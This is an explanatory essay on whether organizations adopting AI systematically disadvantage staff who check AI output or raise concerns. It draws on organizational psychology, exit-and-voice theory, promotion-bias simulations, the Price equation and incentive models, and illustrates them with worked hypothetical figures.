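# Do organizations adopting AI select against cautious staff?

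## What does it mean to say an organization selects against caution?

When an organization adopts artificial intelligence (AI), some employees hand it most of their work, while others limit its use, check its output, or warn colleagues about it. An organization selects against caution if its ordinary decisions about hiring, ratings, promotion and dismissal put the more careful employees at a disadvantage, so that fewer of them remain where decisions are made. The hypothesis that this happens applies to adopting organizations, meaning employers that use AI without developing leading models. It also applies to AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, where disputes over departing staff have made the question public. Whether the hypothesis is true remains open.

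Suppose an insurance company has two equally able analysts, Ana and Ben, who want the same promotion. Both use an AI system to draft reports on claims. Ana checks every figure in a draft against the records before she signs it, and she finishes six reports a week. Ben reads the draft through, sends it if it looks right, and finishes nine. In most weeks the drafts are sound and nobody could tell their reports apart. Their manager, who has no opinion about caution and nothing against Ana, promotes Ben because he finishes more reports. Two years later, Ana has left the company and Ben sits on the committee that decides how much checking it requires.

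One promotion doesn't show that an organization selects against caution, since Ben may well have been the better choice. The hypothesis is about what happens to an organization when many such decisions go the same way.

### Who counts as cautious

A cautious user is an employee who limits AI use, or spends extra time checking its output, because of doubts about quality or risk. A concern-raiser is an employee who tells colleagues, managers or outsiders that a use or product of AI may cause harm. Researchers call speaking up at work "voice", and they distinguish promotive voice, which proposes improvements, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm. Concern-raisers use prohibitive voice.

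Being careful and raising concerns don't always go together. One employee may check her figures for years and never mention it to anybody. An engineer at the same company may run AI agents all day and also write to her director that the agents can read customers' passwords, which makes her both a concern-raiser and one of the heaviest AI users there. A third employee hardly uses AI because he finds typing into a chat window tedious. He has no doubts about quality or risk, so he is neither a careful worker nor a concern-raiser.

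A log of AI use would group the engineer with Ben and the bored employee with Ana, so evidence that an employer penalizes low use does not by itself show that it penalizes caution. An employer might also reward staff who check quietly and punish those who warn openly, or the reverse. The term "cautious staff" covers both groups where the difference does not matter.

### Selection, adaptation and silence

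Selection here means a change in an organization's make-up that comes from who joins, who is promoted and who leaves. It is easy to confuse with adaptation, which is a change in the behaviour of people who stay.

Suppose 30 people in a department of 100 check AI output as Ana does. Over a year, 20 people leave, 10 of them checkers, and 20 people join, 2 of them checkers. Of the 80 who stay, 20 were checkers in January and 16 still are in December. The department now has 18 checkers instead of 30. Turnover accounts for eight of the missing twelve (ten left and two joined), which is selection. The other four stayed but stopped checking, which is adaptation. Counting the checkers in January and again in December would show the fall, but not how much of it came from each cause. Working that out requires following individuals and knowing how the newcomers worked before they arrived, since a recruit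 who drops the habit in her first month has adapted too.

Organizational psychologists debated the relative weight of selection and adaptation long before AI. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, disputed Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer's view that people adapt their attitudes and beliefs to their social surroundings, and that the best way to learn about employees is to study those surroundings. Schneider replied that people choose their surroundings in the first place. Laboratory experiments, on which Salancik and Pfeffer relied, remove that choice by assigning people to conditions. In the case of AI, adaptation has a plausible innocent explanation, because the systems have improved quickly and someone who checked every line in 2024 may have good reason to check fewer now.

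Silence means withholding a concern. Silent employees stay in the organization and keep their doubts. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, separates silence from a shortage of suggestions, because an employee who reports nothing may have nothing to report. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes acquiescent silence, in which people expect that speaking would change nothing, from quiescent or defensive silence, in which they fear what would happen to them. Personnel records show neither silence nor its motives, so researchers have to ask. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* used a questionnaire that asked managers whether they had noticed a problem at work, whether they had told someone able to change it, and, if not, why.

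When employees stay silent, an organization can miss many warnings even if nobody leaves. *Workplace suspicion, knowledge hiding, and silence behavior* cites interviews at an American high-technology corporation in which about half the employees felt uncomfortable speaking up. Silence can also result from selection. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* (2026) lists treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluation and promotion decisions among the management practices behind silence. If colleagues see an objector lose a promotion, that one act of selection may also silence several people who keep their jobs.

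The remedy depends on which of these is happening. If cautious people are leaving or not advancing, the employer has to change how it hires, rates and promotes. If they are present but silent, recruiting more of them will achieve little until they can speak safely and see someone act on what they say. If staff have adapted to the tool, they may need more time to check its output, or no remedy if they have learned that it deserves more trust.

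### Where selection can act

Hiring is the earliest point at which an organization can select against caution. An employer that advertises for people enthusiastic about AI will discourage some careful people from applying, and an interviewer may read a candidate's questions about error rates as reluctance. Selection is hardest to observe at this point because employers keep few records of people who never applied.

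Next, managers rate staff. A manager may count output, as Ana's did, or the employer may set a usage target, which is an amount of AI use that it requires or rewards, such as a number of queries a month. A low rating doesn't remove anyone by itself, but managers later use it to decide on pay, promotion and redundancies.

Promotion can change who makes an organization's decisions without changing who works there. A company could employ as many cautious staff as it did five years ago and have none among its directors. Small disadvantages can also compound from one level to the next, so a bias too slight to notice in a single round of promotions may leave noticeably fewer cautious people at the top.

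The last point is departure, through dismissal or resignation. An employer may dismiss someone, sometimes as retaliation, which means harming an employee for raising a concern. An employee may resign out of frustration or for a better offer. Dismissal and resignation can look alike from outside, particularly when a resignation follows a year of poor ratings.

Researchers have studied the match between employees and their workplaces at several of these points. In *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005) pooled 172 studies of how well people fit their job, organization, group or supervisor. The outcomes ranged from attraction to an employer and job offers to performance, withdrawal and length of service. Those studies share an idea that Benjamin Schneider turned into a general theory of organizations.

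### Schneider: misfits do not join, or do not stay

Schneider, an American organizational psychologist, set out the attraction-selection-attrition theory in "The People Make the Place" (1987). He later wrote in *People Management in Work Organizations* (2020) that what an organization is depends on the people it attracts, the people it selects and the people who remain. Accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two trades. Jackson and Chung explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008) that, under the theory, similar people are drawn to an organization, it hires people like those it has, and misfits leave, so its members grow more alike psychologically over time. Schneider's "selection" covers only the employer's choice among applicants, a narrower sense than the one used here.

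According to *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), Schneider predicted that a homogeneous organization would become less able to respond to threats and opportunities, and would stagnate. Unless something counteracted the process, it would decline and eventually die. Schneider was writing about personality in general, but his prediction has particular force if the trait being lost is the habit of noticing what might go wrong.

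The evidence that people in an organization grow alike is real but uneven. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations across American industry and found that managers' personalities varied with the organization they worked for, even after allowing for differences between industries. Because the study looked at a single point in time, it shows that people within an organization resemble one another more than chance would explain, but not how they came to. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018) addressed that question by measuring personality in several waves. It found that hiring contributed most to similarity within organizations, while attraction contributed most to differences between them.

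Other tests have given the theory less support. To test attraction, Bretz, Ash and Dreher showed university students taped job interviews for two invented organizations, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and had them choose between job offers from the two. Of fourteen psychological needs measured beforehand, only the need for achievement differed between the students who chose one employer and those who chose the other. Choosing an employer in a classroom is very different from searching for a job, so attraction may still occur in real labour markets. The finding on attrition is harder to reconcile with the theory, because *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reported no relationship between homogeneity of personality and who left.

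None of these studies measured caution. But if caution follows the same pattern as the traits they did measure, recruitment deserves at least as much attention as the resignations that make the news.

Schneider's theory is hard to apply for two reasons. First, past selection can be hard to detect. Schneider pointed out in 1982 that people sort themselves out of settings that do not suit them, so studies of existing workforces seldom include the extremes. An employer that had been losing cautious staff for ten years might show almost no link between caution and ratings today, because the most cautious people would no longer be there to receive low ones. Second, personality can be confounded with occupation. Jackson and Chung warn that an apparent effect of personality may really be an effect of occupation, since different occupations draw different personalities and compete for money and status.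 Cautious AI users may well cluster in legal and compliance departments, so a company that shrank its legal department to save money could lose cautious people without selecting on caution. Jackson and Chung also stress that other forces push organizations toward variety, so growing sameness is a tendency that can be reversed.

### Hirschman: the people most likely to object leave first

Schneider's misfits leave because they do not suit the organization. The economist Albert Hirschman had earlier described people who leave because the organization they belong to, or buy from, is getting worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he called leaving "exit" and complaining to try to change the organization "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

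Hirschman saw that the people who care most about quality notice a decline first and would complain hardest, but are also the first to leave if leaving is easy. His starting point was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. He argued that competition had made matters worse, not better as economists would have expected, because the customers most troubled by poor service switched to trucks. The railways lost their most insistent critics, and public money covered the lost revenue. He found a similar pattern where parents who cared intensely about education moved their children from public to private schools.

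The argument implies that whether Ana leaves depends as much on her alternatives as on how she is treated. If a competitor values careful analysts, she can go there, and her old employer loses the person best placed to say that its reports were getting worse. If every insurer wants nine reports a week, she gains little by leaving. She may then stay and object, stay and go quiet, or start working as Ben does. Selection by resignation should therefore be strongest where careful employees have good outside offers. Hirschman also recognized that a credible threat to leave can make managers listen and that a wave of resignations can alarm them into changing course, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

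### What would have to be true

Neither account requires anyone to intend the result. Ana's manager wanted reports, and a recruiter who asks for enthusiasm about AI may want people who will enjoy the job. The absence of a policy against caution is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. But this also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because a believer who finds no bias in hiring can always propose a subtler one in "culture fit", and then another. The hypothesis is worth testing only if it can fail, and it fails if any one of three conditions is not met.

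An organization can select against caution only if caution is reasonably stable in a person. If people check AI output only when their employer allows time for it, a drop in the number who check means that staff have adapted, and replacing them would change nothing. Psychologists have long disputed how stable such traits are. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that behaviour varies so much with the situation that broad traits predict little. In a 1982 paper, Schneider sided with those who look for coherence, meaning that a person may act differently in different settings but still in a predictable pattern. He pointed to vocational interests, which tests had found to be remarkably stable over 30 years or more. To count as cautious, Ana must check figures in her next job roughly as she did in this one, but she need not check the AI's draft of a party invitation.

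Caution also has to lower people's ratings, or their chances of being hired, promoted or kept, compared with equally able colleagues. A large number of cautious leavers is not enough, because if 30 percent of both the workforce and the leavers are cautious, the departures don't change the proportion of cautious staff.

Finally, the people who replace cautious staff must be less cautious than those they replace. In the department of 100, if 10 of the 20 newcomers had been checkers instead of 2, turnover would not have reduced the number of checkers, even though checkers left at a higher rate than everyone else. The insurer that lost Ana might replace her with a former auditor who checks more than she did. Establishing whether an organization selects against caution therefore requires counting who joined as well as who resigned.

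## How much can a small disadvantage change who reaches the top?

Small disadvantages compound because each round of promotions draws on the people promoted in the previous one. How many cautious staff reach the top depends on the size of the disadvantage, the number of rounds, and who leaves and joins in the meantime. The figures in this section are calculated from invented rates, so they show what a given disadvantage would do, but not whether one exists.

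### The compounding rule

Suppose that at every level a company promotes 18% of its cautious staff and 20% of their equally able colleagues, perhaps because managers count output and checking takes time. Call the ratio of the two rates w, which here is 0.9. If 5,000 people of each kind start at the bottom, 900 cautious staff and 1,000 others reach the next level, and 162 and 200 the level after that. The number of cautious staff per colleague, which statisticians call the odds, falls by a tenth each time. After n promotions:

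odds at level n = starting odds × wⁿ

The cautious share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the split starts even and w is 0.9, the odds after five promotions are 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the share is 0.59 / 1.59, about 37%. If w is 0.8, the share is about 25%.

| Promotions so far | Cautious share, w = 0.95 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49% | 47% | 44% |
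| 2 | 47% | 45% | 39% |
| 3 | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 25% |

With w at 0.9, a committee that promoted 20 people from a pool split evenly between cautious and less cautious staff would pick nine or ten cautious people, and its members would have no reason to suspect a bias against caution.

### Departures and recruits

Departures compound in the same way. If 85% of cautious staff and 90% of the others stay each year, 44% of the cautious staff and 59% of the others remain after five years, and the cautious share of the cohort falls from 50% to about 43%. If there are also five promotions at a w of 0.9 in that time, the cautious share of those who reach the top is about 31%. Five promotions in five years is very fast. If they were spread over fifteen years with the same yearly departure rates, the share would be about 20%.

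A company replaces people who leave, so its cautious share doesn't keep falling as it would in a single cohort. Suppose one level of a company recruits 60 people a year from outside, half of them cautious, and loses 15% of its cautious staff and 10% of the others each year. The cautious group stabilizes at 200 people and the other group at 300, because at those sizes each loses as many people a year as it recruits. The cautious share therefore settles at 40%. To keep the level evenly split, the company would need 60% of its recruits to be cautious.

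If women and men leave at different rates, the percentage of women in a workforce will not come to match the percentage among new hires. *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women* (2024) describes the assumption that it will as common among employers. *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties* used observed patterns of recruitment, retention and promotion to project women's share of three cohorts of academics. The share rose in each cohort but levelled off at 37% at best.

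The 40% floor depends on a steady supply of cautious recruits, which may not last. *Tipping Points* models how hiring through employees' personal contacts can segregate jobs by sex, and can also desegregate them. If staff recruit people like themselves, so that each year's recruits are only as cautious as the current workforce, the floor disappears. At the same exit rates, a workforce that starts out half cautious would be about 38% cautious after ten years and 27% after twenty, and the share would keep falling. Recruiting cautious people at entry level also does little to raise their share of senior posts if the company fills those posts from within. Five promotions at a w of 0.9 would reduce a 40% share at entry level to 28%.

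### Simulations of bias against women

Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published a much-cited simulation of sex bias in promotion in 1996. *Beyond Gender Schemas* (Valian, 2005) describes the simulated institution as a pyramid of eight levels, initially with equal numbers of men and women at each, and a slight bias toward promoting men that accounted for 1% of the variability in promotion. After repeated rounds, the top level was 65% men and 35% women. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of obstacles facing women faculty of color, reports that the simulation ran until every original employee had been replaced. Under the compounding rule, a w of about 0.92 at each of seven promotions would produce the same result.

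The 1% is the share of the variance in performance ratings that sex explains. *Why so Few, Still?* calls it a 1% downgrade to women's evaluations, which is a different quantity. The bias is small, but larger than "1%" suggests. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average man's rating is a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the average woman's, so a man picked at random would outscore a woman picked at random about 56 times in 100.

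*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modelled more realistic companies than Martell and Emrich's earlier work, with five, six or seven levels. Women kept more of the upper posts in the smaller firms, where fewer competitions separate the bottom from the top. A 5% bias in ratings was not enough to bring women's share of upper posts down to the 17% that the researchers had set as their target. Dividing jobs into line posts, which run the main business, and staff posts, which support it, cut women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30% on its own, and to between 5% and 10% when combined with a 5% bias. Lawyers and compliance officers usually hold staff posts. If cautious AI users cluster in such posts and boards pick chief executives from the line, few of them will reach the top even if every manager rates caution fairly.

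*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) replaces the general bias with six specific ones. Its model company has eight levels. In each promotion cycle, a random 15% of employees leave each level, the people with the best records move up, and the company hires men and women with equal probability. Gender explains about 2% of the variation in the credit people get for projects. Men came to dominate the upper levels, and small, frequent biases contributed most to this. Keeping women off "stretch" projects, each worth three ordinary ones, reduced their numbers at the top but happened too rarely to change every level. If the same holds for caution, a weekly comparison of reports finished could hold Ana back more than one open quarrel about a product. The model also includes a penalty for complaining about unfair treatment, which is closer to the situation of someone who raises concerns.

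How long this takes is less clear. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019) reports a run of a similar model in which, after ten years, a 5% bias left women with 30% of posts at the seventh level and 25% at the eighth. But Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result requires decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant gap in average ratings, and random departures at a low, constant rate. Generative AI has been common in offices for only a few years, and most of today's directors rose before it arrived. If it has already changed who sits on boards, promotion from the bottom can hardly be the main reason. Hiring and departures at senior levels could change boards much faster.

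For the same reason, comparing levels at one time is a poor test. *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women* cites a survey of leading American chemistry departments in 2002 and 2003, in which women were 21.5% of assistant professors and 7.6% of full professors. Part of that gap exists because the departments had hired so few women decades earlier, though unequal treatment may also explain some of it.

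### Why caution is a harder case than sex

These simulations apply only partly to caution. The simulated men and women were equally able, so any gap at the top had to come from the built-in biases or barriers. Caution, however, can change the quality of a person's work, so a w below 1 is evidence of a disadvantage only if the people being compared do equally valuable work.

Managers also seldom know which employees check figures, whereas they do know which are women. They see how many reports each person finishes, or a log of AI use, and neither distinguishes careful people from slow or bored ones. A manager who penalizes slow work won't penalize cautious employees who work fast, which should bring w closer to 1 for cautious staff as a whole. But the gap in output can be much larger than the small biases in the simulations, as with Ana's six reports a week and Ben's nine.

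Finally, the simulations fix each person's sex at the start, so any change in the make-up of the upper levels comes from selection. Employees can quickly stop being cautious, so if the upper levels become less cautious, some of that change may come from people adapting.

### Separating selection from adaptation

The Price equation separates the two. George Price derived it around 1970 to describe evolution by natural selection, but it is algebra, so it holds for any group whose members can be followed over time.

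Let z be a person's caution, measured for example as the percentage of AI-drafted figures that he or she checks. Let v be career success, which is 1 for someone who wins promotion and 0 for someone who does not. Let d be the change in that person's caution by the time of the second measurement, and V the average of v, which is the fraction of candidates who win promotion. Then, comparing all the candidates beforehand with the promoted group afterwards:

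change in average caution = Cov(v, z) / V + E(v × d) / V

The first term is selection. Cov(v, z) is the covariance of success and caution, which is the average of v × z minus the product of the averages of v and z. It is negative when more cautious people succeed less often. The second term is adaptation. E means the average over all the candidates, but only people who won promotion contribute to this term, since v is 0 for the rest.

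Suppose the insurer has four candidates for two posts, and promotes Carla and Ben.

| Analyst | Figures checked before (z) | Promoted (v) | Figures checked after | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| Carla | 60% | 1 | 50% | −10 |
| Dev | 40% | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| Ben | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The four candidates check 50% of figures on average, and the two new managers end up checking 25%. Selection accounts for 20 points of that fall, and adaptation, here Carla's change of habit, accounts for the other five. For selection, the average of v × z is 60 / 4 = 15, and subtracting 0.5 × 50 = 25 gives a covariance of −10. Dividing that by V, which is 0.5, gives −20. For adaptation, the average of v × d is −10 / 4 = −2.5, and dividing by V gives −5.

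This form of the equation leaves out people hired from outside, so it needs another term for an organization that hires. In the earlier department of 100, selection lowered the share of checkers by eight percentage points. Departures account for five of those points, because checkers were 30% of the original staff but 25% of those who stayed, and new hires account for the other three.

A negative covariance may still reflect people's occupations and not their caution, so an employer would have to compare similar people in similar jobs.

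### When the assumptions fail

The compounding rule assumes that w is the same at every promotion, but some evidence suggests that the disadvantage grows as a group becomes rarer. *Unpacking gender discrepancies in academic promotion across STEM fields in Mexico* reports that, at every rank, women's promotion rate fell as women made up less of the applicant pool. Du and colleagues cite studies of managers, law students, blue-collar work groups and the Israeli army in which a higher proportion of men was associated with more bias against women. If w starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.05 at each further promotion, the cautious share after five promotions is 24% instead of 37%. If w instead rises in equal steps from 0.9 to 1, because senior jobs reward judgement more than speed, the share is 44%.

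The rule also reduces everything to an average rate, which can mislead. Meldgin and colleagues found that a difference in how widely two groups' ratings vary can often have a larger cumulative effect than a difference in their average ratings. This could matter a good deal if cautious staff do equally well on average but have steadier results. Suppose their spread is four-fifths as wide as everyone else's, and a company with equal numbers of each group promotes only people more than two standard deviations above the average (measured by the wider spread). Cautious staff would get 21% of the promotions, even though nobody had underrated them. They would also make up only 21% of the people equally far below the average, so a company that dismisses its worst performers would lose few of them. Meldgin and colleagues did find that gender bias had less effect when departures depended more strongly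 on performance.

Learning can raise or lower the share of cautious staff at the top. Cautious users may catch up with their colleagues while remaining careful, by getting quicker at checking or finding out which outputs need it. If the disadvantage disappears after two promotions, their share at the top is 45%. They may instead learn that checking isn't rewarded. If a tenth of the cautious staff at each new level give up the habit, their share after five promotions falls to 21%, partly because some have stopped being cautious rather than being passed over.

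An employer may also correct the imbalance deliberately. If w is 0.9 for four promotions, favouring cautious staff by 20% at the fifth would raise their share at the top from 37% to 44%. *Tenure Track Policy Increases Representation of Women in Senior Academic Positions* compared academic promotions before and after a tenure track was introduced. Women's promotion rate was 1.14 times men's before the change, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 1.64 times men's afterwards. Even so, the policy was not enough to achieve gender balance. Correcting an imbalance in caution would be harder still, because personnel files don't record who is cautious.

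The weakest assumption may be that promotion leaves people's caution unchanged. A director who answers for a whole department's mistakes has more reason to worry about them than an analyst does, and senior staff at AI developers are reportedly more worried than their juniors. Suppose w is 0.9, but one in twenty of the non-cautious staff promoted at each step becomes cautious. The two effects cancel exactly, and every level is half cautious. If one in ten changes, the top level is 61% cautious even though managers have favoured less cautious candidates at every step. An organization can therefore have mostly cautious leaders and still select against caution lower down.

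## Why might performance measures miss the value of caution?

Managers can count the reports an analyst finishes far more easily than the mistakes she prevents. If pay and promotion depend on that count, careful employees will fall behind colleagues whose work is worth the same or less. The ratio w would then be below 1 because managers were passing over people whose caution benefited the organization on balance. Economists and organization theorists have modeled several ways this could happen, nearly all before AI reached offices. The assumptions behind these models hold in only some workplaces.

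### Rewarding output draws effort away from checking

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a factory worker should produce a lot and produce it well. If the employer can count the output but can't judge its quality, paying by the piece may increase output but lower quality.

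In the version of the model closest to Ana's job, an employee divides her attention between two tasks. She likes working up to, say, 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides those hours. On a fixed salary she will do what her manager asks, perhaps 25 hours of drafting and 15 of checking. If the manager then adds a small bonus for each report, she can earn more by drafting instead of checking, so she moves all 15 hours to drafting. If an unchecked report is worthless, the bonus has made her work worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered contracts that combine a salary with a rate per unit of measured output. They proved that under these assumptions the best such contract sets that rate at zero, even for an employee who doesn't mind uncertain pay.

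Real employees rarely switch so completely. A more general version of the model gives the best bonus when the employer can measure drafting but not checking:

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × k) / (1 + risk adjustment)

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour of drafting, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of checking, and k is the hours of checking the employee gives up for each extra hour of drafting. The risk adjustment grows when output is a noisy measure of effort or the employee dislikes uncertain pay. If an hour of drafting is worth $60, an hour of checking is worth $90, and each extra hour of drafting displaces 40 minutes of checking, the top line is 60 − 90 × 2/3, which is zero. The employer should then pay no bonus for output. If checking were worth more than $90 an hour, the employer would do best to penalize output. But if the two tasks help each other, a bonus for output would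 encourage more checking. Ana might, for example, learn from checking how to write better instructions for the AI system.

All the employees in this model are alike, so it predicts that they all adapt by checking less. Selection requires people who differ in how readily they drop an unrewarded task. *Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) describes a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which workers differ in both their productivity at a rewarded task and their willingness to do an unrewarded one. Firms use incentive pay to attract and keep the most productive people, and work such as risk management falls below the level best for society. Someone like Ana, who keeps checking when it earns her nothing, would be paid less than an equally able colleague who stops.

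### Nobody records the errors that did not happen

Steve Kerr's 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, describes a broader version of the problem. In one of its cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were paid too little but rarely when they were paid too much, so the measure missed most overpayments. Employees were also judged on the percentage of claims the office settled within two days, so writing to a doctor for clarification would have counted against them. New staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

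Success at preventing problems is even harder to record. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why methods such as lean production have produced dramatic results in a few companies but so little in most. They attributed this mainly to how a new improvement effort interacts with the physical, economic, social and psychological structures around it, and found that it had little to do with the methods themselves.

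Timing is central to their explanation. When staff take time away from maintenance or training to meet a target, output rises at once, while the damage builds up slowly. A manager who has just put pressure on them sees the rise and concludes that they had been slacking. If Ana's manager tells her to hurry and she stops checking her figures, she finishes nine reports that week instead of six. The wrong figures may surface a year later in an audit or a lawsuit, when nobody connects them with the instruction to hurry. If she had kept checking, the problem would not have arisen, and her manager would have had no particular reason to thank her.

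### How lucky risk-takers come out ahead

Even if an employer recorded every error and counted it fully against the person who made it, the employer could still rank its staff wrongly, because serious errors are rare.

A hypothetical company has 50 cautious employees, who each produce work worth 100 a year, and 50 fast ones, who each produce work worth 110 but have a 2% chance each year of making an error that costs 1,000. Errors cost an average of 20 a year per fast employee, which reduces each one's expected value to 90. After one year, about 49 of the 50 fast employees have made no error, and each of them outranks every cautious colleague. After three years, about 47 still have clean records. If the company promotes its ten best performers, all ten will be fast, although a cautious employee's expected value is 11% higher.

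Waiting longer helps little. A fast employee would have to work for about 34 years before they were more likely than not to have made an error. A manager with five fast employees has a 74% chance of seeing no errors from any of them in three years. Even if head office compared all 50 fast employees with all 50 cautious ones over three years, the fast group would be ahead about one time in five.

The ranking goes wrong because the losses are rare and large. The next table keeps the expected loss at 20 a year but varies how often losses occur and how large they are.

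| Errors by each fast employee | Fast employees ahead of every cautious colleague after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance of losing 1,000 | 49 of 50 | 47 | 41 |
| 20% yearly chance of losing 100 | 40 of 50 | 26 | 5 |
| About 20 errors a year, each costing 1 | 0 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

A manager whose staff send out twenty small mistakes a year will soon learn whose work needs correcting. Performance measures are therefore probably fairest to cautious users in work where errors are common and customers report them quickly, and least fair where an AI system is nearly always right but occasionally makes a disastrous error. As AI systems become more reliable, errors will become rarer in some work, moving it from the bottom row of the table toward the top.

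The example also assumes that caution is worthwhile. If the error cost 500, the two groups would be equally valuable, and if it cost less, the manager would be right to promote the fast employees.

### When the best record is a bad sign

A manager who knew the figures in the example would treat an output of 110 as a warning, since only people who skip checks reach it. Jerker Denrell, who studies strategy and learning, has examined when outstanding results should raise suspicion. His research summary, *top performance and strategic opportunities*, describes a 2012 paper in which he and Chengwei Liu showed that moderately high performers can have higher expected skill than the very highest performers. Their argument assumes that success makes further success more likely, more strongly in some cases than in others, and that an observer sees only the results.

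A perfect record can be weaker evidence of skill than a record with one failure. At a hypothetical insurer, half the analysts are skilled and have an 80% chance of success in a quarter unaffected by earlier results, while the rest have a 50% chance. Half of each group work in jobs where every quarter is independent. In the other jobs, analysts who succeed in the first quarter get the best clients and keep succeeding, while those who fail get the worst clients and keep failing. After eight quarters, 91% of the analysts with seven successes are skilled, but only 66% of those with eight are, because most perfect records come from jobs where the first result determines the rest.

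*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) tests whether repeated selection corrects such mistakes, using a model in which performance is skill plus luck. Skill is either 1 or 0, each equally common at the start, and the worst performers drop out in every period. Luck has the same distribution for everybody, so nobody takes more risk than anyone else. If luck changes every period, the skilled share of the survivors keeps rising because each period is a new test.

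If people instead keep the luck they started with, the result depends on how common extreme luck is. When luck follows a standard bell curve, 87% of those who score above 2 are skilled, as are 94% of those who score above 3. Denrell and colleagues also simulated a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. Under that distribution, the shares are 63% and 59%, and only 53% of those who score above 10 are skilled. As the cutoff rises, the skilled share first climbs from 50% and then falls back toward it, because the people who pass the highest cutoffs owe their scores almost entirely to luck.

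Ben's luck is mostly the kind that can change, since he runs a new risk of a serious error each year. An employer that waited long enough would see him make one. But an early promotion can prolong the effects of good luck. It brings an analyst better assignments and more capable staff, which improve his later results regardless of his skill, and he may no longer draft the reports in which his errors would have appeared.

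### Promotion contests favour overconfidence

Promotion to chief executive is a contest with one winner, and such contests favour people whose results vary widely. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, modelled managers competing for the job. The managers differ in ability, which nobody can observe directly, and each chooses how risky a project to run. The board sees the results but not the risks, and it promotes the manager whose results suggest the most ability. All the managers dislike risk, but overconfident ones underestimate it and so take more.

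A difference in how widely results vary can be enough to decide who wins, as with the steadier cautious staff in the previous section. If ten candidates have the same average results, but the results of five vary twice as widely, one of those five will come first about 78% of the time. One of them will come last just as often, but when there is only one post, coming last is no worse than coming second.

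In Goel and Thakor's model, ordinary managers are more averse to risk than shareholders would like, so a moderately overconfident chief executive makes worthwhile investments that a rational one would turn down. Overconfidence increases the company's value up to a point, then reduces it. A board could therefore be right to select against caution, at least for posts where too much caution is more common than too little.

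Organizations that focus on removing their worst performers may favour caution instead. Denrell and colleagues cite earlier research in which selection eliminated practices with highly variable results, even when they had the best average results. A hospital or airline that dismisses people after one serious error and promotes slowly might therefore become more cautious over time.

### How competition between firms changes the outcome

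An employer that undervalues cautious staff should lose ground to competitors, since a rival could hire them for less and do better work. Whether this happens depends on who bears the losses from errors, and when.

Suppose one firm employs the cautious staff from the example and another employs the fast staff. If the fast firm promptly pays the full cost of its errors, it earns 90 per employee against the cautious firm's 100 and loses ground. If its customers or the public bear the whole cost, it earns 110. The two firms earn the same when the fast firm pays half. If it pays less than half, it can cut its prices, and the cautious firm must copy it or shrink. Delay has a similar effect. A firm that discounts future losses at 10% a year would have no preference between the two kinds of staff if it paid the full cost of each error about seven years late.

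Banking before the 2007–2009 crisis is the standard example. *Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2014) recounts the common criticism that banks paid managers generously for investments with high short-term returns and large risks that emerged only later. Governments then had to rescue failing institutions, so taxpayers bore part of the loss.

The economists' own explanation, in *Seeking Alpha*, is that managers can leave before their risks materialize. In their model, at least half of managers are bad at handling risk and the rest are good at it. At first nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. A firm can give a manager a routine project, whose return doesn't depend on skill, or a demanding one, which returns more than the routine project if the manager is good at handling risk and less if he is bad at it. The firm learns a manager's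 ability for certain only if he stays until the demanding project's return is known.

If managers cannot change employers, each firm soon learns which ones to trust with demanding projects. It can also use some of the profit from good managers to support the pay of bad ones. When managers can move, rivals bid up the pay of proven managers, which leaves no profit to support the others. Managers who fear what their results will show then have a reason to leave early. The next firm gives them another demanding project, so bad managers keep handling risks that suit only good ones.

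In this model, the managers who most dislike risk to their own pay have the strongest reason to keep changing employers, which increases the risk to everyone else. Being careful about one's career is evidently a different trait from being careful about one's work. Acharya and colleagues also found conditions that weaken the effect. Managers move less as their reputations become clearer, search costs keep some from moving, and mobility can do more good than harm if it helps people find employers who suit them better. The model assumes that managers have no savings, which exaggerates their need for protection.

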